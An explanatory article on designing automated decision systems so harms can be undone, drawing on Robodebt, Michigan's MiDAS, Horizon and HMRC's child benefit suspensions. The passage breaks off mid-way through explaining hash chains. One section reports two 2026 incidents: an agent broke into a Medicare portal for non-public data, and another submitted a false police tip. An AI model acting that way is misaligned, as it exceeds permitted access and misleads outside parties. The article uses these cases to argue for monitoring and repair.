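# Designing AI deployments so that harms can be undone

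## What it takes to undo a harm

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to decide who qualifies for a benefit, who owes money and who may be committing fraud. An error in such a system can affect thousands of people in the same way. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its operation) then has to work out how much of the harm it can undo. It can easily correct a wrong figure in a database, but it has no power to reverse a bankruptcy or an eviction that the error caused. How much harm becomes impossible for the deployer to reverse depends heavily on choices it makes before launch, such as what the system stores about each decision and how quickly it starts collecting money.

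### One false debt

Brian Russell, an electrician in Michigan, found out that the state had charged him with unemployment fraud when it took $11,000 from his 2015 tax refund. As Undark reported in *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, he went to an office of the state's unemployment agency and learned that the full bill was $22,000. He called the agency "probably hundreds of times", and when he got through, an employee told him he had missed the 30-day window to appeal. A university law clinic took his case anyway to an administrative law judge, who dismissed the charge. The agency refunded most of the money, though Russell said it still owed him about $1,500. In the meantime he had declared bankruptcy, gone without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement.

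Cancelling the charge and returning the $11,000 is *restoration*, which means putting a person or system back in the state they would have been in without the error. The agency could do this because it controlled both the charge and the money. Interest on the refund would be *compensation*, which is money or other benefits given for a loss that nobody can restore, in this case the time Russell spent without the money. The bankruptcy, the missed treatment and the move are *knock-on harms*, later losses that follow from the first wrong decision. *Residual harm* is whatever remains after restoration and compensation.

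Knock-on harm does not always become residual harm. A credit bureau can delete a bad entry, for example. An eviction is harder to reverse, because by the time anyone admits the mistake, a new tenant probably lives in the flat, and evicting that tenant would only shift the harm to someone else. The evicted family can get money towards another home, but not their old address or the children's old school. Some losses have no substitute. In Australia, where a welfare scheme known as Robodebt produced similar false debts, a royal commission found that despair over them had led some recipients to take their own lives. Felicity Button got back the $11,571 that a debt collector had taken from her bank account. She told SBS News, in *$548.5 million*, that no amount of money would "bring the person back".

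Michigan's courts have had to decide whether a refund is enough to undo the harm of taking someone's money. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's ruling in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its own findings "null and void", and it later returned everything it had taken. Bauserman had filed a class action three weeks before that declaration, and he continued to seek damages after the refund. The agency argued that the refunds had already redressed the harm. The Center for Civil Justice (2020), a legal aid organisation, replied in a brief to the court that people had lost houses and declared bankruptcy in the meantime. The brief is advocacy, and much of its evidence is general statistics about poor households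 in Michigan, but the court's majority agreed with its legal position. The court held, by four votes to three, that people in Bauserman's position could sue the state for money damages because they had no other adequate remedy.

Carmelita Colvin's loss came from her record, not from missing money. A county sheriff's office turned her down for a job in 2017 because of the fraud charge and debt on it, and a judge dismissed the charge only in early 2020. Other cases went further into the legal system. FOX 2's *Michigan residents wrongly accused of unemployment fraud by glitch* cites a court document that attributes 1,100 bankruptcies to the agency's error, along with 350 guilty pleas by people who had committed no fraud. Some of those families might have gone bankrupt anyway, since they had recently been out of work, and such doubt is one reason claims for knock-on harm are slow to settle. A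 more basic difficulty, as the guilty pleas show, is that the agency can void its own finding in an afternoon, but the courts, credit bureaus and employers that acted on it each have to reverse their own decisions.

### The recovery chain

Undoing a harm takes six steps. Somebody must notice that the system is wrong. The deployer must stop it, find the people it has wronged, and reconstruct what should have happened to each of them. Reconstruction requires a *decision record*, which stores the inputs, the rule or model version, the output, the human actions and the notices needed to redo one decision. The deployer must then reverse the decision and compensate for any harm that reversal doesn't repair. These steps form the *recovery chain*, and each can handle only the cases that the previous one passed along.

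Losses add up fast. Suppose a system has wronged 100,000 people, and the deployer has already noticed the fault and stopped the system.

| Step | Success rate among those who got this far | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer finds the person | 95% | 95,000 |
| Records are intact | 80% | 76,000 |
| Deployer corrects the decision | 90% | 68,400 |
| Payment reaches the person | 70% | 47,880 |

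The product, 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70, is about 0.48, so more than half of the victims end up without full redress, even though none of these rates looks disastrous to the team responsible for it.

The weakest step also limits the total. If payment succeeds only 70% of the time, 30,000 people will be left out even if every other step works perfectly. If the deployer can afford to perfect only one step, perfecting the search for people would raise the total from 48% to 50%, while perfecting payment would raise it to 68%. A deployer that has focused on its search and never tested its payment process has probably put its money in the wrong place.

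The percentages can be multiplied here because each rate covers only the people who got through the previous step. If four departments each reported a rate for all 100,000 victims, the same four rates could leave anywhere from 35% of victims getting through every step (if every failure hits a different person) to 70% (if the failures all fall on the same people). Real failures probably overlap to some degree. For example, someone who has moved house twice is harder to trace and is also more likely to have closed the old bank account.

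The table leaves out noticing and stopping because they determine how many people it counts. At full scale, Robodebt sent out 20,000 notifications a week, according to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), so a month's delay meant about 80,000 more letters. Delay also gives people affected earlier more time to miss rent or go bankrupt. The 48% covers only decisions and payments, so Russell would more or less count as one of the successes.

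The recovery chain has to begin with the deployer, because an appeals process leaves the first move to the victims, who have the least information. Philosophers call the idea behind appeals recourse. Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, defines it as the systematic capacity to reverse unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, and argues that people cannot make long-term plans without it. That seems right, and an appeals process is worth having, but most of the wrongly accused in Michigan never used it. According to the State of Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period in question. Nobody had appealed in another 62,784 cases, and the agency overturned 69% of those when it finally reviewed them itself.

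### Five cases

Most of what anyone knows about recovery at this scale comes from public scandals. Five of them carry much of the evidence.

Australia's Robodebt software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Welfare recipients then had to rebut the inference that they had under-reported their income or face a demand for repayment, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The scheme began with pilots in 2015, went to full scale in September 2016 and lasted until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) puts the number of people with debts at 433,000, while SBS News gives about 526,000.

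The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more than 35,000 parents, according to Blokker's *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and, when it suspected fraud, demanded the whole year's money back, sometimes over a clerical error. From 2013, a machine-learning model helped choose which parents to audit, using indicators such as a foreign background.

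Michigan's MiDAS, the system that accused Russell, ran without human review in most cases between October 2013 and August 2015. It searched claimants' and employers' records for discrepancies, charged people with fraud and added penalties of 400%. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, MIRS News Service reported. The agency reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part.

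Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Bugs made the system report cash shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, liable for them. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people on Horizon evidence, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

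In 2020 the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades instead. The model took teachers' rankings of their pupils and fitted the grades to each school's past results. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, almost 40% of the grades issued on 13 August were lower than teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the model's results four days later.

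Only the Dutch case involved a learned model, which chose whom to check; officials then applied a harsh all-or-nothing policy. Horizon was faulty bookkeeping software that made no judgement about anyone. Ofqual's model was a fixed statistical formula. Robodebt ran on fixed rules, and so did MiDAS as far as court documents show, since the agency had not published the details. Both made the same averaging error. Kevin Grifka, another Michigan claimant, earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. According to the lawsuit that Undark describes, the agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work. Human involvement did not reliably catch this error. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*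 (2017) reports on cases in which staff had played some part. The agency had overturned 6,872 of them by then, and in 72% of those reversals it had originally averaged quarterly wages.

The type of software made little difference to the people affected. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, defines automation as the use of data to create digital defaults for decisions, which fits all five cases better than any account of the code. The software's output stood unless somebody disproved it. A Robodebt recipient who did not reply was charged a debt, and a sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall had to pay it. Every deployer then faced the same six steps to undo the harm, whatever had gone wrong in the software.

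The technology matters most when the deployer has to reconstruct the right answer. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so the deployer can search its files for everyone the rule affected. Horizon's bugs were intermittent, so one branch's accounts were weak evidence about another's. Redoing a learned model's decision requires the exact version that made it. Sometimes the right answer cannot be recovered. Some Robodebt recipients had received too much, but without old payslips nobody could say how much. The English pupils had never sat the exams, so strict restoration, which would mean giving each pupil the grade they would otherwise have earned, was never possible.

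### What changes with an AI agent

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools that can change things outside it. A chatbot can draft a letter for a person to decide whether to send, while an agent with the right permissions can also send the letter, update the customer file and transfer money.

In a hypothetical example, a property company's agent has access to the company's email, tenancy files and credit bureau account. Somebody asks it to chase unpaid rent, and it matches one debt to a stranger with the same name as the tenant. Within a few minutes, it writes a note in the tenancy file, emails the stranger a demand, reports a default to the bureau and asks a debt collector to recover the money.

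In each of the five scandals, the original error was in records that the deployer controlled or could order its contractor to correct. Here the error is in four places, and the company controls only the note, which it can delete. The email is already in someone else's inbox, the bureau has its own procedure for disputes, and the collector may have sold the debt on. Each outside system has its own rules about what can be reversed, even if the agent's action has an exact inverse. The company may also need logs from three other organisations to establish what its own agent did.

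The stranger is harder to trace, having never rented from this company. Benefit agencies had files on the people they wronged, even if the addresses were old, and the Post Office knew who ran its branches. The property company's only record of the person it has harmed is an email address and a name that it believes to be someone else's. This is a difference of degree, since older systems hurt outsiders too. Clarke and colleagues use the word "usees" for people whom a system affects materially although they take no part in it, such as the dependants of someone on welfare. But a benefit agency could usually reach a dependant through the recipient, whereas a search of the property company's customer records would turn up the tenant, who has lost nothing.

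## Noticing the harm and stopping the system

A faulty system keeps harming people until somebody turns it off, so the amount of harm to undo depends largely on when that happens. If each decision affects a different person, the number of people harmed is the number of decisions per week, times the error rate, times the number of weeks before the system is stopped. For example, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them wrong harms 50 people a week. That adds up to 400 people if the deployer stops it after 8 weeks, and 5,200 if the deployer takes two years.

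Those 5,200 people have also waited longer. If everyone stays wronged until the halt, the average wait is half the period, which is 4 weeks in the first case and 52 in the second. The total wait is then 1,600 person-weeks in the first case and 270,400 in the second. A delay 13 times as long produces 169 times as much waiting, because the earliest victims are still waiting while new ones join them.

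Later weeks also tend to cause more knock-on harm than early ones. A family that misses one week's benefit may be able to borrow from a relative. By the third month, their savings may be gone and the landlord may have gone to court. Some harm happens when a deadline passes. Brian Russell's right to appeal in Michigan expired after 30 days, so he was much worse off on day 31 than on day 30.

### Robodebt's five years of warnings

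The Australian government had legal advice against Robodebt before the scheme existed. The Department of Human Services, which would run it, described the idea in a June 2014 minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice, and in November 2014 it learned that the proposed averaging of income "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the royal commissioner found no evidence that this advice went any further.

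Once the scheme was running, recipients appealed, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to rule that averaging was unlawful. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had read neither a key ruling nor the 2014 advice, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). But the branch had 400 people, which works out to about 33 decisions per person per year. Most rulings would have mattered only to the person who appealed, but a ruling that the method was unlawful applied to every debt it had produced, so a single one should have reached someone who could stop the scheme.

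In 2018, the Department of Social Services consulted the law firm Clayton Utz because of an article by Terry Carney, a professor and leading critic of the scheme, and another tribunal ruling against averaging. In August, the firm advised in a draft that the averaging was impermissible. The department never had the draft finalised and never acted on it. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the draft should have prompted an immediate suspension, or at least a request for advice from the Solicitor-General.

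Then Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman with a $40,000 debt, went to court. In March 2019 a government solicitor advised the department that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The department recalculated her debt from her actual income and dropped it, so the court never ruled on the scheme. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes emails in which officials chose to do this rather than let the test case proceed. A ruling might have helped everyone else affected by the scheme. If a deployer settles the cases it expects to lose, an appeals process can correct errors one at a time for years without stopping the system.

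Accounts differ on how the responsible minister handled legal advice about the scheme. Stuart Robert, who took the role in May 2019, said his department had not shown him the solicitor's advice. Later that year the Solicitor-General advised that the scheme was unlawful. Renee Leon, then the department's secretary, testified that Robert dismissed this advice when she presented it, as InDaily reported in *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023). Robert denied it and said he took the advice to the prime minister "within two hours", according to InQueensland's *Ex-minister tells inquiry he defended robodebt policy even when he had doubts* (2023). In both accounts, ministers kept defending the scheme in the meantime. Robert told the commission that a personal opinion might be wrong, and that a minister had to keep to the cabinet's position until formal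 advice arrived.

The halt in November 2019 came eight months after the solicitor's advice, fifteen months after the Clayton Utz draft and five years after the first warning. The scheme had been at full scale for 38 months. If it raised debts at an even pace, about a fifth of them came in the last eight months. On the lower of the published counts, those debts affected about 90,000 people, and the debts from the last fifteen months affected about 170,000. These figures are rough because the real pace probably varied.

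Several people could have stopped the system. The Department of Social Services could have insisted on its own legal advice, the Department of Human Services could have switched off the software it ran, and any of the ministers could have ordered either department to act. But the officials who had the legal advice were often not the ones running the system. People at each level also had a reason to wait for something firmer, such as a final version of a draft or an opinion from a more senior lawyer, and the letters went out while they waited.

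### The child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake in 2025 but stopped much sooner. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and parents who move abroad usually lose it. It checked its claimants against Home Office air travel records to find parents who had left without saying so. Staff opened an enquiry on each match, suspended the payments at once and wrote to the parent asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what followed.

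A pilot in 2024 had gone well by HMRC's standards. Experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and removed anyone who still had a job in Britain. Of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC then suspended, 61% turned out to be ineligible. For the full rollout, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. It also sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries an untested form with more than 70 questions. The data match now covered the previous five years instead of one, which nobody at HMRC had planned or noticed.

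The travel records included people who had booked a flight and then cancelled, and missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry. Families in Northern Ireland fared worst because many fly home through Dublin and cross a land border without passport checks. One Belfast mother told The Detail, in *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*, that the demand for bank statements, school letters and hospital records felt "Kafkaesque".

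HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October. By April 2026 it had cleared 14,156 (59%) and found 38% ineligible. Some of those it cleared may not have been entitled, because HMRC had by then begun accepting confirmation by telephone. But the late payroll check alone cleared 5,327 people, so HMRC already had evidence of a British job for more than a fifth of the claimants when it suspended their payments.

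HMRC learned of the error through telephone calls, members of parliament and the press. It realised around mid-October that it had to act, and it stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. Even this short delay added many enquiries, because the rollout was still accelerating. HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. In the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October it opened 9,839, about two-fifths of the total. The simple formula assumes a steady number of decisions per week, so it underestimates the harm from delay when a system is still growing.

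Stopping new enquiries did not restore payments to families who had already lost them. HMRC had to do that separately, and did so fairly quickly. It completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, and it backdated the payments. It could not tell auditors how long reinstatement took on average, because it had not kept that figure. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

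HMRC took weeks to act and Robodebt's operators took years, partly because HMRC could restart a payment without conceding that the whole programme was unlawful, and already held payroll data that settled many cases. HMRC's victims were also easier to believe. A parent who had lived in Belfast throughout could show that she had never emigrated, while a Robodebt recipient had to produce payslips from years before.

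HMRC still missed earlier signs. The Detail obtained figures showing that the pilot's error rate for Northern Ireland families was almost 80%, which the overall result had hidden. HMRC also knew from the pilot that nearly four in ten of the people it suspended would be eligible, but it had not thought of their lost income as harm. Its own assessment described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden".

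### Agents whose victims saw nothing

Parents notice when a payment fails to arrive. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on outside organisations that noticed nothing at all.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the welfare and health payments agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this timeline from documents the government tabled in parliament.

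OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell the agency, which then took a day and a half to open the email. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. The company accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but the portal had a security hole that only Services Australia could close. Other intruders could have used it during those 29 days.

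The second agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips, indicating that it might have information on a case. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. Anthropic, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is true, but in this case it was because a spam filter caught the tip. If a detective had spent August investigating it, that time could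 not have been recovered.

An appeals process does not help in cases like these, because nobody knows there is anything to appeal. The evidence is in the developer's own logs, and the developer has to search for it. The search is more urgent when an agent works quickly. An agent that took 1,000 actions an hour with the same 5% error rate would harm 400 people in a working day, long before a monthly review of its logs. The developer can at least sort the logs by consequence, so that someone checks the same day any run in which an agent submitted a form or got past an access control on a site the developer does not own.

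### Alarms that work without a scandal

The easiest warning sign to monitor is the rate at which people object, but it has to be measured for the one system in question. HMRC monitored complaints about child benefit as a whole and saw no increase, which is unsurprising because the suspended families made up about 0.3% of claimants. Calls about the travel-data enquiries were more informative. The calls HMRC handled each week never exceeded 10% of active enquiries in the first seven weeks, but reached 13% in the week beginning 29 September. If HMRC had set a limit of 12% in advance and stopped the system at the end of that week, it would have avoided suspending about 14,000 people's payments. HMRC had set no limit, although the right one is easier to choose in hindsight.

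Unlike objections, random audits also catch errors affecting people who never object, who were the great majority in Michigan. Suppose a deployer can tolerate a 1% error rate. Its staff redo 100 randomly chosen decisions every week, and the system suspends itself if 4 or more are wrong. When the true error rate is 1%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. When the true rate is 5%, the audit has a 74% probability of triggering a suspension in the first week and a 93% probability of doing so within two weeks. At 1,000 decisions a week, that would usually mean about 100 victims or fewer, compared with 5,200 if the errors continued for two years. Staff would have to redo a tenth of the work by hand, though the deployer could reduce the sample once the system had proved reliable.

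The audit works only if the staff use better evidence than the system does. A Robodebt auditor who averaged the same annual income would have approved the same false debt. The auditors also need to break their results down by group, or a national average will hide a failure in Northern Ireland.

The suspension should be automatic because people find reasons to wait, as the officials behind Robodebt did. With an automatic threshold, the system stays off unless somebody argues successfully for switching it back on. A cap on volume also limits the harm, even when every alarm fails. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, checked every case and gave parents at least a month to reply before suspending any payments. At that pace, even with the 2025 error rate, only about 240 eligible families would have faced enquiries in eight weeks, and replying to the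 letter would have cleared them before they lost any money.

Thresholds cover only what somebody thought to measure, so a named person also needs the power to halt the system on other grounds, such as a legal opinion. HMRC had no such person. Its internal auditors found that the programme had no senior responsible owner, and staff had agreed at a workshop to drop the early payroll check. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches. Services Australia now has an official who is accountable for AI and oversees high-risk uses. Such an official would have helped with Robodebt only if they had received the legal advice directly and could have stopped the letters without first persuading a minister.

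### The harm done by halting

Switching off a system also hurts the people it serves correctly. If it makes 1,000 decisions a week and 5% are wrong, a one-week halt spares 50 people a wrong decision and delays a correct one for 950, so the halt is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does more than 19 times the harm of a week's wait. A false fraud charge easily does that much harm, but a small underpayment that the deployer will correct next month does not. If staff can process half the cases by hand without errors, only 475 people wait for a decision that would have been right, and the threshold falls to 9.5 times.

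A deployer can often stop only the harmful part of a system. HMRC stopped opening enquiries but kept paying child benefit, and Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income but kept paying welfare. Neither change cut off anyone's support, because the fault was in the process that took money away. But a deployer that handles payments and recoveries in a single process has to stop both.

Pausing fraud checks costs public money. HMRC postponed 14,666 matched cases until the second rollout, and many of those claimants were presumably ineligible and kept collecting benefit. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, four months of wrongful payment comes to about £460 for a one-child family, which HMRC can claim back. If HMRC had continued with the same error rate, it would have suspended payments to about 8,700 more eligible families. A £460 overpayment is much easier to put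 right than a missed rent payment, so pausing was the better choice.

The manual service is the hardest part to improvise because it needs people who still know how to do the work. When its experienced staff were delayed, HMRC dropped the early payroll check because it thought the temporary workers could not manage it. By the end of October, it had trained those workers to do a simplified version.

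## Records that let a decision be redone

Once a deployer has stopped a faulty system, it has to work out what should have happened to each person. HMRC could clear thousands of child benefit claimants using payroll data it already held. Robodebt's software had only an annual income figure for most of the people it charged, which is not enough to calculate a fortnightly benefit.

A decision record should hold enough for staff to establish both what the system did and what it should have done.

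| What to store | Why staff need it later |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they stood at the time | Files change, so a rerun on today's data may give a different answer |
| The source of each input and the period it covers | An annual figure and a fortnightly one can look alike in a database |
| The version of the rule or model, with its settings | It identifies everyone else who got the same treatment |
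| The output, including any score or amount | The refund is the difference between this and the right amount |
| Whatever a person changed or approved | Without it, Michigan could not have compared its computer's error rate with its investigators' |
| The notice, with its date and address | It shows whether the person had a fair chance to object before the deadline |
| Later uses of the result | A seized tax refund and a report to a credit bureau each need their own correction |

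If the records include the inputs, the software version and the output, staff can replay a decision by running the same software on the same data. A replay shows what happened, but it repeats the mistake if the software never had the fact that mattered. To find the right answer, staff need the facts on which the decision legally depends.

### Three people with the same annual income

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (This is a simplified version of the Australian income test.) Three people each earn $26,000 in a year of 26 fortnights. Each claims the benefit for the last 13 fortnights, reports no earnings and receives $6,500.

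Robodebt's method divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that each person earned $1,000 every fortnight. At that income, the benefit should have fallen by half of $900, to $50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and charges each of the three people $5,850.

| | Fortnightly pay, first half | Fortnightly pay, second half | Debt from averaging | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
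| Worked, then lost the job | $2,000 | $0 | $5,850 | $0 |
| Worked evenly all year | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| Found work as the claim began | $0 | $2,000 | $5,850 | $6,500 |

The first person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The third owes more than the software charged. An annual income of $26,000 is consistent with any debt from zero to the entire benefit, so neither a cleverer formula nor a learned model would help. A model could estimate which of the three patterns is most common, but establishing what a particular person owes requires records of what that person earned in each fortnight.

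Robodebt left recipients to find those records and, as Clarke and colleagues put it, to "prosecute their innocence". Some of their former employers had closed by then. The department had legal powers to get payroll records from employers and had used them before Robodebt, but that took staff time, and the scheme was meant to save labour.

A deployer can check before launch whether its records will be enough to redo a decision. It can take a few dozen past cases with known answers, show staff only what the new system will store, and ask them to work out the right decision in each. If they can't do it then, they won't be able to do it five years later for 400,000 people.

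### Income apportionment

Australia had been making a similar error on a smaller scale for decades. Welfare law counted income in the fortnight when a person earned it, but payslips often covered different dates from the fortnights people had to report on to Centrelink, the welfare agency. The Department of Social Services' *Do you have a Centrelink debt?* (2026) explains that when a payslip didn't show the exact days worked, officials used income apportionment, dividing the pay evenly across two or more reporting periods. Unlike Robodebt, this method started from a real payslip, so it could misplace income by weeks but not by most of a year.

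It could still produce a wrong debt. Under the simplified test above, apportioning a $2,000 payslip that straddles two reporting fortnights puts $1,000 in each and reduces the benefit by $450 twice, or $900 in total. If the person did all the work in the first fortnight, the correct reduction is $500, because the benefit cannot fall below zero, so apportionment overcharges them by $400. If the payslip is for $1,000 instead, apportionment undercharges them by $50, because it reduces the benefit by $400 when the correct reduction is $450. The payslip is the same whichever days the person worked, so nobody can tell from it whether there was an error.

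The public learned in August 2023 that the method was unlawful. The department estimated that officials had used it for over three decades and that 2.9 million people might have debts affected by it. There were 5.3 million such debts, worth $4.3 billion, an average of about $800. To recalculate a debt, staff would need a roster or timesheet showing which days the person worked, perhaps in 2004. Few people keep those records, and few employers would still have them.

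Parliament changed the law instead. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* made apportionment a valid method for past debts, set up a scheme of one-off payments, and allowed work to restart on about 160,000 paused debts. A government assessment published by the Office of Impact Analysis (2025) called the practical effect on individuals "minimal", since the change would "simply confirm an existing debt amount". The effect is minimal only relative to that existing amount, and nobody knows how large it is relative to what the law required at the time.

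The scheme covers debts from employment income between 20 September 2003 and 6 December 2020, including those already repaid. *Australian Government*, a guide from the Tasmanian welfare organisation TasCOSS, lists payments equal to the whole debt for debts under $200, then $200 for debts below $2,000, $400 for debts below $5,000, and $600 for anything larger. Applications close on 29 January 2027, and anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to take legal action. The payments depend on the size of the debt because nobody can calculate the size of the error. A person whose $900 debt was $400 too high therefore gets the same $200 as a person whose $900 debt was too low.

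Since 7 December 2020, Australian law has counted income when the employer pays it. Payslips show the payment date, so officials no longer have to guess. If a deployer can't get the records that a rule requires, changing the rule may be easier, provided the deployer does so before charging anyone.

### Horizon's records and the courts

In the Post Office's case, the records existed, but it often didn't look at them. Fujitsu, the company that built and ran Horizon, kept an archive of the transactions entered at branch counters. The Post Office could request extracts from it, while a sub-postmaster could see only the branch's own reports. When the Court of Appeal reviewed a group of convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it found that in many of the cases the Post Office had never obtained the archive data. In those cases, nobody had searched the data for signs of bugs or shown that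 any money was actually missing.

The law made this easier. English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. The repeal of section 69 took effect just as Horizon was reaching branches. From then on, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, and the best evidence was in an archive that only the prosecutor could request.

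According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that a new presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, and Section 69 was also a weak safeguard, because a short statement from somebody familiar with the computer often satisfied it. But the presumption determines which side loses when nobody has checked. Because the Post Office did not have to show that Horizon was reliable, the unopened archive weakened the defence rather than the Post Office's own case.

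Ministers also worry about delay, since almost all criminal cases now involve some computer evidence. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that partly addressed this worry. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), it would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, so prosecutors would have had to prove reliability only where there was a real dispute. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt".

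Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government planned to deal with the issue through court procedure rules. On 1 May 2026, the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for consultation with the peers who had taken part in the debate, but the draft is narrower than what they had asked for. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing statutory conditions, and the committee's minutes record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs. The presumption remains in force, and the draft would not remove it.

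Older cases show that decisions are harder to review when the records are gone. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which the Post Office distributed on floppy disks. When Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, first raised the Capture prosecutions, the Post Office told him it had no information on the system, and former users and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. In March 2026, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Beamish told the Lords that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it, by which time the convicted woman had died.

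### Recording how the system came about

A record of one decision will not show why the system worked as it did. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a framework for showing this. The framework comes from English administrative law, in which a judge reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the official followed a proper process and seldom whether the outcome was right. The paper calls a system "reviewable" if an outsider can examine its whole process in this way.

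The framework divides the life of a system into four stages. Commissioning covers procurement, the definition of the problem and the assessment of likely effects. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making includes deployment, everyday use and the consequences for people. Investigation covers audits and disclosure. At each stage the organisation asks who might later demand an explanation, such as a regulator or a court, and keeps the information they would need. That information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Cobbe and her co-authors warn against recording everything, because a mass of irrelevant files can hide a fault as effectively as secrecy. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which staff fail to record something because they don't realise it matters.

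The early payroll check was dropped from HMRC's child benefit checks at the commissioning stage. A perfect log of the suspensions would have shown when each payment stopped, but not who had dropped that check or why. Robodebt's central fault, going ahead despite legal advice, also came at the commissioning stage.

But a system can be reviewable without being correctable. A judge with complete files on Robodebt could have seen exactly how the averaging worked and who had approved it, but still could not have calculated anyone's true debt. The framework starts from who may demand an explanation. A deployer that wants to undo harm also has to ask what information it would need to calculate each person's correct result. The framework also lets the organisation judge what is "proportionate", and an organisation that expects no complaints will probably decide that it needs very little.

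### Showing that nobody has altered the log

The deployer usually holds the log, and after a scandal it may have a reason to change it. A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, or fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct another text with the same one. The method works like this:

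1. When the system makes its first decision, it computes a fingerprint, h₁, from the log entry.
2. For the second decision, it computes h₂ from the new entry and h₁ together. Every later fingerprint likewise combines the new entry with the previous fingerprint.
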